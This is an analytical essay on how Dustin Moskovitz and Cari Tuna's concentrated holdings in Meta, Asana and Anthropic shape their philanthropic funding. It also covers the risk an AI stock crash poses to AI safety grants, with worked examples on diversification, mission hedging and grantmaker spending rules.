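24/7 Wall St. values Asana at about $1.5 billion, which at $9.46 a share implies about 159 million shares. Asana had more shares than that in early 2022, when Moskovitz's 84.3 million were close to half of the total. The valuation therefore probably leaves out the Class B shares, which do not trade on the exchange.

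Moskovitz's own purchases give a better estimate of his remaining Asana stake. He owned about 104 million shares after September 2022 and planned to buy up to 30 million more in 2023. If he has kept them, his stake is worth between $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion. That is about 90% less than the roughly $11 billion that his approximately 77 million shares were worth at the 2021 peak, even though he has since added at least 27 million shares. It is also less than the $1.8 billion he put into Asana between January 2020 and September 2022.

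A fall in Asana's stock could now hurt the couple's giving much less than it did in 2022, when their shares lost about $4.7 billion in value. If the company failed, they would lose roughly half as much as Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026.

### A stake in Anthropic

The couple's investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did far better. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had started the company because they wanted one that put safety first. Moskovitz was among its earliest investors and attended board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

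In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, their spokesman Mike Levine told The New York Times in an article that Jacobine quotes. They already planned to give away virtually all of their wealth, so the transfer mainly made their plan to give away the stake irrevocable. Most of the gain came after the transfer. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at a record $1.5 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026.

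Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 the next day, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). By 2 December they were trading at about $113, 36% above the offer price.

Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic to promote safety, that AI was developing too quickly, and that the company and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". A slowdown could easily reduce the value of the stake, so he was arguing against the financial interest of the nonprofit he had given it to.

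Levine would not name that nonprofit, and its legal form determines how much outsiders can learn. If the Good Ventures Foundation received the shares, its tax return for the year to June 2025 should list the gift. A charity that hosts donor-advised funds would report only combined figures for all its funds. A social welfare organisation would not have to publish its donors' names, and it could spend much more of the money on lobbying. Even a public record would show only the value on the day of the gift, so a stake worth $3 billion at the listing might appear as just over $125 million.

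The Times put the stake's value in the billions, which leaves a wide range. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, a 0.2% holding in Anthropic would be worth $3 billion, or almost four years of Good Ventures' giving at the 2025 rate. A 0.5% holding would be worth $7.5 billion, nearly as much as the foundation's net assets in June 2024.

It is also unknown when the nonprofit can sell. Many Anthropic employees must wait until spring 2027 before they can sell or give away most of their shares, Pollard reports, and early investors often accept similar limits. The value of a stock like this can change a great deal in a few months, as it did when Asana lost almost half its value in about six weeks at the end of 2021.

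The money also may not pay for AI safety, since the nonprofit could support global health, politics or anything else its legal form allows. The volatile assets behind Coefficient Giving's larger commitment to GiveWell in July 2026 may include the stake, but they may also include shares that Anthropic's founders and staff could donate.

### New donors with the same stock

Those founders and employees could give far more than Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is 14 times as much as Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own.

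Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. The estimate assumes $370 billion of new charitable assets and donors who spend a tenth of them each year. Berger compared the result to four or five Gates Foundations.

Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money, along with the OpenAI Foundation. But Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's donors would give through his organisation, because each of them would decide separately. He also rejected the idea that it was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation".

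If the money does come, Coefficient Giving will depend much less on one couple, but it may again depend on a few share prices. A thousand Anthropic employees who donate stock are unlikely to all lose interest in a cause at once, as a single donor can, but they would all lose money if Anthropic's share price fell.

The table shows what would happen if AI companies' shares fell by 64%, as Meta's did in 2022, and all other assets kept their value. In this scenario, the budget falls in proportion to the assets, and the bar follows the formula Open Philanthropy used for global health. The last two columns use Open Philanthropy's slower and faster rates of diminishing returns.

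| Share of money in AI companies | Fall in budget | Rise in bar, scalable charities | Rise in bar, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 26% | 12% | 34% |
| 60% | 38% | 20% | 62% |
| 80% | 51% | 31% | 105% |

The couple's stake alone would probably put them near the top of the table. If their other assets were worth $28 billion, roughly the estimate for early 2022, an Anthropic holding of $3 billion would be about 10% of the total, and one of $7.5 billion would be about 21%. Their foundation's AI-related stocks would add to that. Large gifts from Anthropic's staff could move Coefficient Giving into the lower rows.

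Other funders might not be able to fill the gap. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if Anthropic's shares fell. The field would then lose money from several funders at once, as it did in November 2022.

### Warnings about an AI crash

Benjamin Todd, who had questioned Karnofsky about how much the bar rose in 2023, warned about this well before the listing. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, pointed out that many AI safety donors owned AI stocks, citing Good Ventures' remaining Meta shares and other donors' stakes in Anthropic. He thought a crash could halve donors' capital but expected a milder shortage than in 2023.

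Todd used the chipmaker Nvidia to judge how likely a crash was. He calculated about a 15% chance that its stock would fall by more than half within a year, based on the price swings that option traders expected. A reader got about 5% by looking instead at how much the price of options that pay out in a crash changes when the stock price moves slightly. Even a 5% chance is too high for a charity to ignore when it signs a five-year lease.

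Todd argued that a crash could also make people who had warned about powerful AI look like alarmists for a while. That would bring AI safety groups more attacks in the media, hurt their morale and make it harder for them to change policy. He advised the groups to plan for a shortage.

Chip and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion of value in July 2026, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*, which criticises AI shareholders for choosing very well-tested charities while keeping their wealth in a single stock. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding would rise and fall with those companies' value. Stan used Redwood as an example of this problem.

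Stan's concern is strongest for a serious accident. If an AI system caused great harm, investors might sell AI shares just when the public most needed outside researchers to find out what had happened.

### Does the money arrive when it is needed?

The usual reply is the same argument made for the foundation's own AI stocks, that they should pay most when AI advances fastest. Investors call this mission hedging, and Todd considered it the only comforting thing about a crash.

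Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar of safety work does 3 units of good if it advances quickly and 1 if it advances slowly. A donor with $100 million in unrelated assets can expect to do 200 million units of good. Another donor owns AI stock that will be worth $150 million if AI advances quickly and $50 million if it advances slowly. The stock's average value is also $100 million, but this donor can expect to do 250 million units of good.

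The advantage depends on how closely the stock follows AI progress. If the stock goes the expected way only 70% of the time, the expected good drops to 220 million units, and at 50% the advantage disappears. The example also treats every dollar as equally useful. If halving the money doubles the value of the last dollar, as Open Philanthropy assumes for fields where it lacks better data, the AI stock is better only if it goes the expected way more than about 76% of the time.

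*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Under most of the assumptions it tests, putting money into a mission hedge does less good than putting it into a diversified portfolio that uses some borrowed money. The hedge does better when the asset is very volatile and follows AI progress very closely.

The events of 2022 suggest that the hedge is unreliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, four weeks after Meta's low and during Open Philanthropy's pause on most new AI safety grants. Nvidia's stock had also fallen that year, by about 60% according to Todd. Rising interest rates had pushed down share prices while AI was improving quickly. A stake in a single company is an even less reliable hedge than one in the whole industry, because AI could advance rapidly while a competitor overtakes Anthropic.

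An AI boom also makes safety work more expensive. Coefficient Giving recruits people who could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and it was considering raising pay to compete for them. Some of the extra money from a rise in AI shares would therefore go towards hiring the same people at higher salaries. Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 staff in 2026, but it warned in March that its AI grants might not grow dramatically that year.

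Some readers of Todd's essay objected to AI investments on principle. One compared AI safety donors who own AI companies to climate donors who own oil companies, and said they would be reluctant to support a pause. Another suggested putting the shares in a foundation or donor-advised fund so that the donors wouldn't profit personally. The couple did something similar with their Anthropic stake in 2025. But the first reader replied that people who hope to give away a billion dollars still have a reason to want the company to succeed.

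Todd shared some of this concern but thought selling would cost too much. He guessed that if AI transformed the economy, AI companies could grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half. Donors who held only an index fund might then miss 90% or more of the gains from AI stocks, in the situation where he thought money would matter most.

### Charities prepare for money that may not come

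Global health charities gain nothing from such a hedge, but they are also preparing for the new money. GiveWell expects substantial new philanthropic money and increased its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years. It estimated that its lower threshold could lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made. If the new money did not arrive and GiveWell raised its threshold again, grants like these would be the first to fall below it.

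GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, spent part of 2026 building a supply chain to provide many more phones. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told Pollard that he was cautiously optimistic but could not foresee what would happen. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role in funding work for animals. Having more midsize donors would protect his organisation if one of them changed their mind, but not if Anthropic's stock fell and many of them worked there.

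## Was it a mistake to keep so much in two stocks?

Meta stock made Moskovitz and Tuna richer than an index fund would have, at least between the 2012 listing and late 2026, while Asana stock made them much poorer. These outcomes don't show whether holding was wise, because nobody could know in advance which company would recover. But the couple could have given more Meta shares to their foundation before 2022 and let it sell them almost tax-free. Moskovitz also had no tax reason to buy more Asana stock.

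### What holding earned

The best argument for a founder to keep his shares is that he can lose more than a third of their value to tax if he sells them himself. The table starts with $100 of Facebook stock at the listing price of $38. In the second row, the founder donates the stock, and the foundation sells it, pays 2% excise tax and buys a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In the third, he sells the stock himself, pays the top 2012 tax rates of 15% federal and 13.3% California, and buys the same fund with the rest. The index figures are estimates that include reinvested dividends.

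| $100 of Facebook stock, May 2012 | End of 2021 | 3 November 2022 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | $885 | $234 | $1,660 |
| Donated, then moved into the index | $430 | $340 | $720 |
| Sold by the founder, then moved into the index | $320 | $250 | $520 |

The last column uses a Meta share price of $630.99, from InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026), and the index's close that day, from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

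By late 2026 the Facebook stock was worth more than twice as much as the index fund. But at the 2022 low, it was worth less than the index fund of a founder who had paid the full tax ten years earlier.

The starting date also matters, because Meta built its whole lead over the index in its first eight years as a listed company. An investment of $100 in Facebook stock at the roughly $20 a share that Moskovitz received in August 2012 would have grown to about $3,200, against about $670 in the index. The same amount invested in the stock on 30 September 2020, the day Asana listed, would have grown to only about $240, almost exactly what the index returned.

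The same comparison for Asana starts from its opening price of $27 and uses the later tax rates of 1.39% for the foundation and 37.1% for the founder.

| $100 of Asana stock, September 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | $276 | $51 | $35 |
| Donated, then moved into the index | $140 | $120 | $240 |
| Sold by the founder, then moved into the index | $90 | $70 | $150 |

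At the end of 2021, after 15 months, money in Asana was worth nearly twice as much as the same money in an index fund, and both stocks looked like successes. Five years later, even a founder who had paid the full tax on selling would have had four times as much money in the index as in Asana. The final figures use the $9.46 share price reported by 24/7 Wall St. and the index's close in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

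Keeping both stocks appears to have done better than selling them and paying tax, but worse than donating them early. This assumes, as estimated earlier, that the couple began 2022 with 37% of their available assets in Meta and 20% in Asana. For every $57 in the two stocks, they would have about $72 in late 2026 if they had kept every share. Donating the shares and moving the money into the index would have produced about $93. Selling the shares themselves and investing what was left after tax in the index would have produced about $59, or somewhat more if they owed less tax on the Asana shares that Moskovitz had bought recently.

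### Did Moskovitz know the companies better than the market did?

An owner might also keep a stock because he knows the company well. *Concentrated Stock Portfolios*, a report by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, advises families to reduce a large holding in one company unless they can control the company's operations or are confident that the stock will outperform.

Moskovitz had little say over Facebook, but he ran Asana and held most of its votes. If an insider's knowledge were a good guide to share prices, he should have done better with Asana than with Meta.

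He was right that Asana would grow. It expects revenue of $862 million to $864 million this fiscal year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Asana Q3 2027* (2026), about six times its revenue in the last full year before the listing. But investors in 2021 had already paid for that growth and more, so even an insider who judged the product and its customers well could still pay too much for the shares.

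His purchases of Asana shares are harder to defend than his decision to keep his original stock, because he spent cash on them and avoided no tax. Between June 2021 and September 2022 he spent about $1.37 billion. Those shares are now worth at most about $430 million, whereas the same money in an index fund would have grown to roughly $2.5 billion. A partial defence is that $350 million of what he spent went to Asana itself and may have supported the value of the shares he already owned.

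### What usually happens to a single stock

Investors can expect a higher return for bearing the risk that the whole market will fall, because they cannot avoid that risk by owning more companies. They can avoid most of the risk that one company will fail, so they should not expect a higher return for taking it.

The investor and essayist Michael Dickens estimated in *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset*, last updated in April 2022, that an average stock has the same expected return as the market but two to three times the risk. He measured risk by standard deviation, or how far returns typically stray from their average. For the largest 1% of companies, which Facebook joined when it listed, he put the standard deviation at 27% a year, compared with 16% for the market. That is about 69% higher, close to the 68% difference that Cambridge Associates reports between single stocks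 and a diversified portfolio.

A stock can have the same average return as the market and still be likely to lag it. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) illustrates this with a stock that rises or falls by 20% each year with equal probability. After two years, $100 becomes $144, $96, $96 or $64, each equally likely. The average is $100, but three of the four paths lose money. Over many years, a few very large gains keep the average far above the typical result.

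Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, then examined nearly 26,000 American stocks between 1926 and 2016. Only 42.6% earned more over their listed lives than one-month US Treasury bills, a very safe form of government debt. Only 30.8% beat the market over their listed lives, and 37.3% did so over single decades. When lifetime returns were rounded to the nearest 5%, the most common result was a loss of 100%. The best-performing 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain over Treasury bills.

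The gains have since become more concentrated. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) found that 46 companies produced half of the net gain between 1926 and 2025, down from 89 in the period to 2016. The median stock lost 6.9% over its life.

These odds are too pessimistic for Facebook in 2012. They give a tiny company that soon failed the same weight as a giant, and Facebook was already large and profitable. But even among stocks still trading at the end of 2016, which leaves out the failures, only 39.4% had beaten the market. So a founder with no special information should have expected his stock to lag the market, though perhaps not by much.

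Bessembinder points out that a long-term investor who particularly values a small chance of an enormous gain might still prefer a concentrated portfolio. A grantmaker has less reason to do so, because its first dollars do more good than its last. Under the formula for GiveWell's charities, with an exponent of 0.375, ten times as much money does only about 4.2 times as much good.

Meta's recovery is also weak evidence that holding through the fall was wise. *The 4% Problem* (Public Markets, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley research on six companies that created exceptional wealth, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia. Their worst falls averaged 80%, about the same as for stocks in general. An owner therefore could not tell from a 77% fall like Meta's whether the stock was a future winner. From the end of 2022, Meta's price rose more than fivefold, while Asana's fell by another 31%.

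This reasoning still holds when selling is taxed, but diversification takes longer to pay off. Using returns from 1973 to 2013, Dickens calculated that moving from one stock into a global portfolio with some borrowed money was as valuable as a guaranteed extra 3.7% a year. At that rate, a seller would need 11 years to make up for a 33.3% tax, about 13 years for a 37.1% tax, and less than five months for the foundation's 1.39% tax. The 3.7% figure may be far off for the future, but even then a foundation would make up for its tax much sooner than a founder would.

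### Why a volatile fund does less good

A grantmaker can't wait for its investments to recover from a bad year as easily as a private investor can, because it has staff and grantees to pay in the meantime. A charity that dismisses its researchers can't count on rehiring them a year later, and some interrupted projects never restart.

Suppose two funds each start with $1,000 million and give away 10% of their assets at the end of every year. Both earn an average of 10% a year, but one earns exactly 10% every year while the other gains 50% in some years and loses 30% in others. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

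| Year | Steady fund's return | Steady fund's grants | Volatile fund's return | Volatile fund's grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | 110.0 | +50% | 150.0 |
| 2 | +10% | 108.9 | −30% | 94.5 |
| 3 | +10% | 107.8 | −30% | 59.5 |
| 4 | +10% | 106.7 | +50% | 80.4 |
| Total grants | | 433.4 | | 384.4 |
| Left after four years | | 960.6 | | 723.4 |

The volatile fund ends with a quarter less money despite having the same average return, because a 50% gain and a 30% loss together add only 5%, while two gains of 10% add 21%. The order of the good and bad years affects how much the fund gives away, but not how much is left at the end. If its two good years had come first, the volatile fund would have given away more than the steady one.

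The effect on the work is larger. Suppose each project costs $10 million a year and achieves nothing in its first year, which it spends hiring. The steady fund supports ten projects throughout and gets 30 productive years. The volatile fund starts 15 projects, cuts them to nine and then five, and starts three new ones in the last year. It gets 19 productive years, 37% fewer than the steady fund, though it spends only 11% less on grants.

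Open Philanthropy avoided the worst of this because it did not give away a fixed share of its assets. The share it gave away roughly tripled in 2022, which was possible only because it had been so small before.

### How much risk can a donor afford?

Most people invest cautiously because losing half their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. Before 2022, many effective altruists thought donors should be bolder. *Selecting investments based on covariance* treats this view as commonly accepted and concludes from it that altruists don't need to worry much about diversification.

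The usual reason, discussed in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (Christiano, 2013), is that each donor provides only a small part of all charitable money. If one small donor loses everything, charities barely notice.

That reasoning depends on the donor's size. Suppose a field receives $100 million, and halving that would double the value of the last dollar. If a donor who provides $1 million of it bets the whole amount on a double-or-nothing coin toss, the field ends up with $101 million or $99 million. On average, that does as much good as a guaranteed $99.995 million, so the risk costs the field only about $5,000. If a donor who provides $70 million makes the same bet, the field ends up with $170 million or $30 million. That does only as much good as a guaranteed $71 million or so, and the risk costs the field about $29 million.

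In AI safety, Good Ventures was much closer to the second donor.

Risk does less harm when the charities a donor supports can easily use more money. With the exponent of 0.375, the large donor's gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed $89 million, instead of $71 million. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, similarly argues that donors should be roughly neutral about risk when they support large charities that can keep growing, but should avoid risk when they support small start-ups. Much of AI safety in 2022 consisted of small, new organisations.

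Small donors should also consider what large donors own. Dickens argued in *Uncorrelated investments for altruists* that an altruist should look for investments that do well when other altruists' investments do badly. In the example above, suppose the large donor's coin toss leaves the field with either $170 million or $30 million. A small donor who holds the same stock has twice as much to give in the first case and nothing in the second. On average, his gift does 30% as much good as one of constant size. If his investments move in the opposite direction, it does 170% as much.

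Dickens suggested commodities, which have been only weakly correlated with share prices, and funds that bet on some stocks and against others. He estimated that moving into an uncorrelated asset could help even if its expected return were 1% a year, compared with 3% for the usual mix of stocks and bonds. In his example, the new portfolio would be worth a guaranteed 0.7% a year, or $7,000 on $1 million. He called the example illustrative and probably inaccurate.

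One reader objected that Dickens was giving up too much return. He wrote that donors often give away a larger share of their money in a downturn to spare charities from inefficient cuts, which leaves a smaller gap for small donors to fill. He recalled that Princeton University had done this when its endowment halved around 2008 (the loss was actually closer to a quarter), and had argued that its high earlier returns still left it better off than a cautious investor. Dickens, who had not considered the point, replied that higher payouts in bad years leave less money for later ones, but he conceded that he had overstated the value of low correlation relative to higher returns.

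Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants support the reader's account of how donors behave. They also support Dickens's answer, because the fall in assets still reduced the funding Open Philanthropy planned for later years.

*Against much financial risk tolerance* challenged the bolder view more broadly after FTX's collapse, arguing that donors to the same causes often lose money together and that an endowment in safe bonds would have done much more good in 2022, when money became scarce. A critic replied that the overall US Treasury market lost about 13% that year, so only cash or very short-term debt would have been safe. The critic also thought donors could bear more risk than private investors, because poor people's needs do not closely follow share prices and a donor can always find another person to help.

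The essay's author answered that effective altruists had given too little weight to reasons for caution. One such reason is habit formation, which means that people used to a level of spending suffer more when they have to cut it. A charity with employees and leases has a similar problem.

The case for caution is stronger for Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy provided more than half of what GiveWell raised in 2022, so it was a large donor in at least part of global health, though the critic is probably right about the field as a whole, where governments and many other donors also pay. In AI safety, the other large funder had its wealth in cryptocurrency, which fell in the same year as Meta and Asana stock.

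*Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* says that altruists should try to improve the whole pool of money behind their causes instead of perfecting their own portfolios. In 2021, a small AI safety donor following this advice would have avoided Meta. Good Ventures owned most of the pool, so for it the advice meant ordinary diversification.

Dickens allows one exception for concentrated holdings. Someone who works at a private company may be the only altruist able to own its shares, and keeping them can make altruists' combined investments more diverse. This could have justified holding Asana before it listed in 2020. After that, any donor could buy the stock, and Moskovitz's stake was also too large a part of those combined investments to qualify.

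### What would have softened 2022?

#### Giving and selling earlier

The couple had already used this remedy for part of their fortune, and it worked, since the foundation lost far less than they did personally.

If they had also donated Moskovitz's 16.3 million Class B shares in Meta at the end of 2021, and the foundation had moved the money into an index fund, the foundation would have had about $4.4 billion at the end of 2022 instead of $2.0 billion in Meta stock. Spent at 8% to 10% a year, the pace Open Philanthropy considered best for GiveWell's charities, the extra $2.5 billion would have supported $200 million to $250 million of grants a year. Global health's usual 70% share of that would have roughly covered the $150 million cut.

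By November 2026, though, the index fund would have been worth about $1.3 billion less than the Meta shares. The couple would also have given up any other use of the money, and perhaps part of the tax deduction. Under the 5% rule, the foundation would have had to pay out about $270 million more a year. Good Ventures could have met this requirement by paying more of its existing grants through the foundation.

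Asana was harder to diversify in this way. The foundation would have had to sell nearly all the stock it received, and other shareholders would probably have been alarmed if the chief executive gave away half the company for immediate sale. However, Moskovitz could have stopped buying more Asana stock.

#### Averaging several years' assets

Many endowments base their spending on average assets over several years, so that one bad year has less effect. The table compares that method with spending 8% of the latest year-end value. Assets at the end of 2021 are set at 100. Later years except 2024 roughly follow Open Philanthropy's reports, and the figures for 2019, 2020 and 2024 are assumptions.

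| Year-end | Assets | 8% of latest value | 8% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 | – | – |
| 2020 | 80 | – | – |
| 2021 | 100 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 2022 | 52 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 70 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 | 85 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Averaging turns a sudden 48% cut into a 14% decline over three years. But it also keeps the budget falling after the assets start to recover, and if a loss is permanent, it lets the fund overspend for years.

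The rule would have helped most before the 2022 crash. Near the top of the market, Open Philanthropy announced a plan to give GiveWell's charities $500 million a year. Under the table's assumptions, the three-year average was 20% below the peak, which would have suggested a plan of $400 million. The later cut to $350 million would have been $50 million instead of $150 million, and GiveWell would have had less reason to expect a surplus.

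The rule would not have helped AI safety grantees much, because Open Philanthropy was already spending far less than its longtermist capital allowed. Averaging the value of its own assets also could not have replaced FTX's money.

#### Keeping a cash reserve

The foundation already had a reserve, which spared it from selling shares near the 2022 low.

But the reserve did not prevent the cuts, because Open Philanthropy based its budget on what the donors could afford over their lifetimes, not on how much cash they had. The reserve would have protected charities from the cuts only if the donors had set some of it aside for grants they had already planned and accepted having less to give later.

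Protecting the $500 million plan for 2022 would have taken another $150 million. Reserves are expensive to hold for long, because American stocks returned 10.1% a year between 1926 and 2025 while Treasury debt returned 3.3%, according to *The last century was great for US stocks* (Morrow, 2026). At those rates, keeping $150 million out of the stock market costs about $10 million a year in expected returns, and a reserve equal to all $650 million of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants would cost about $44 million a year. The smaller reserve would have been worth its cost to keep a promise to charities for one year, but it could not have sustained a $500 million budget through a recovery that took about four years.
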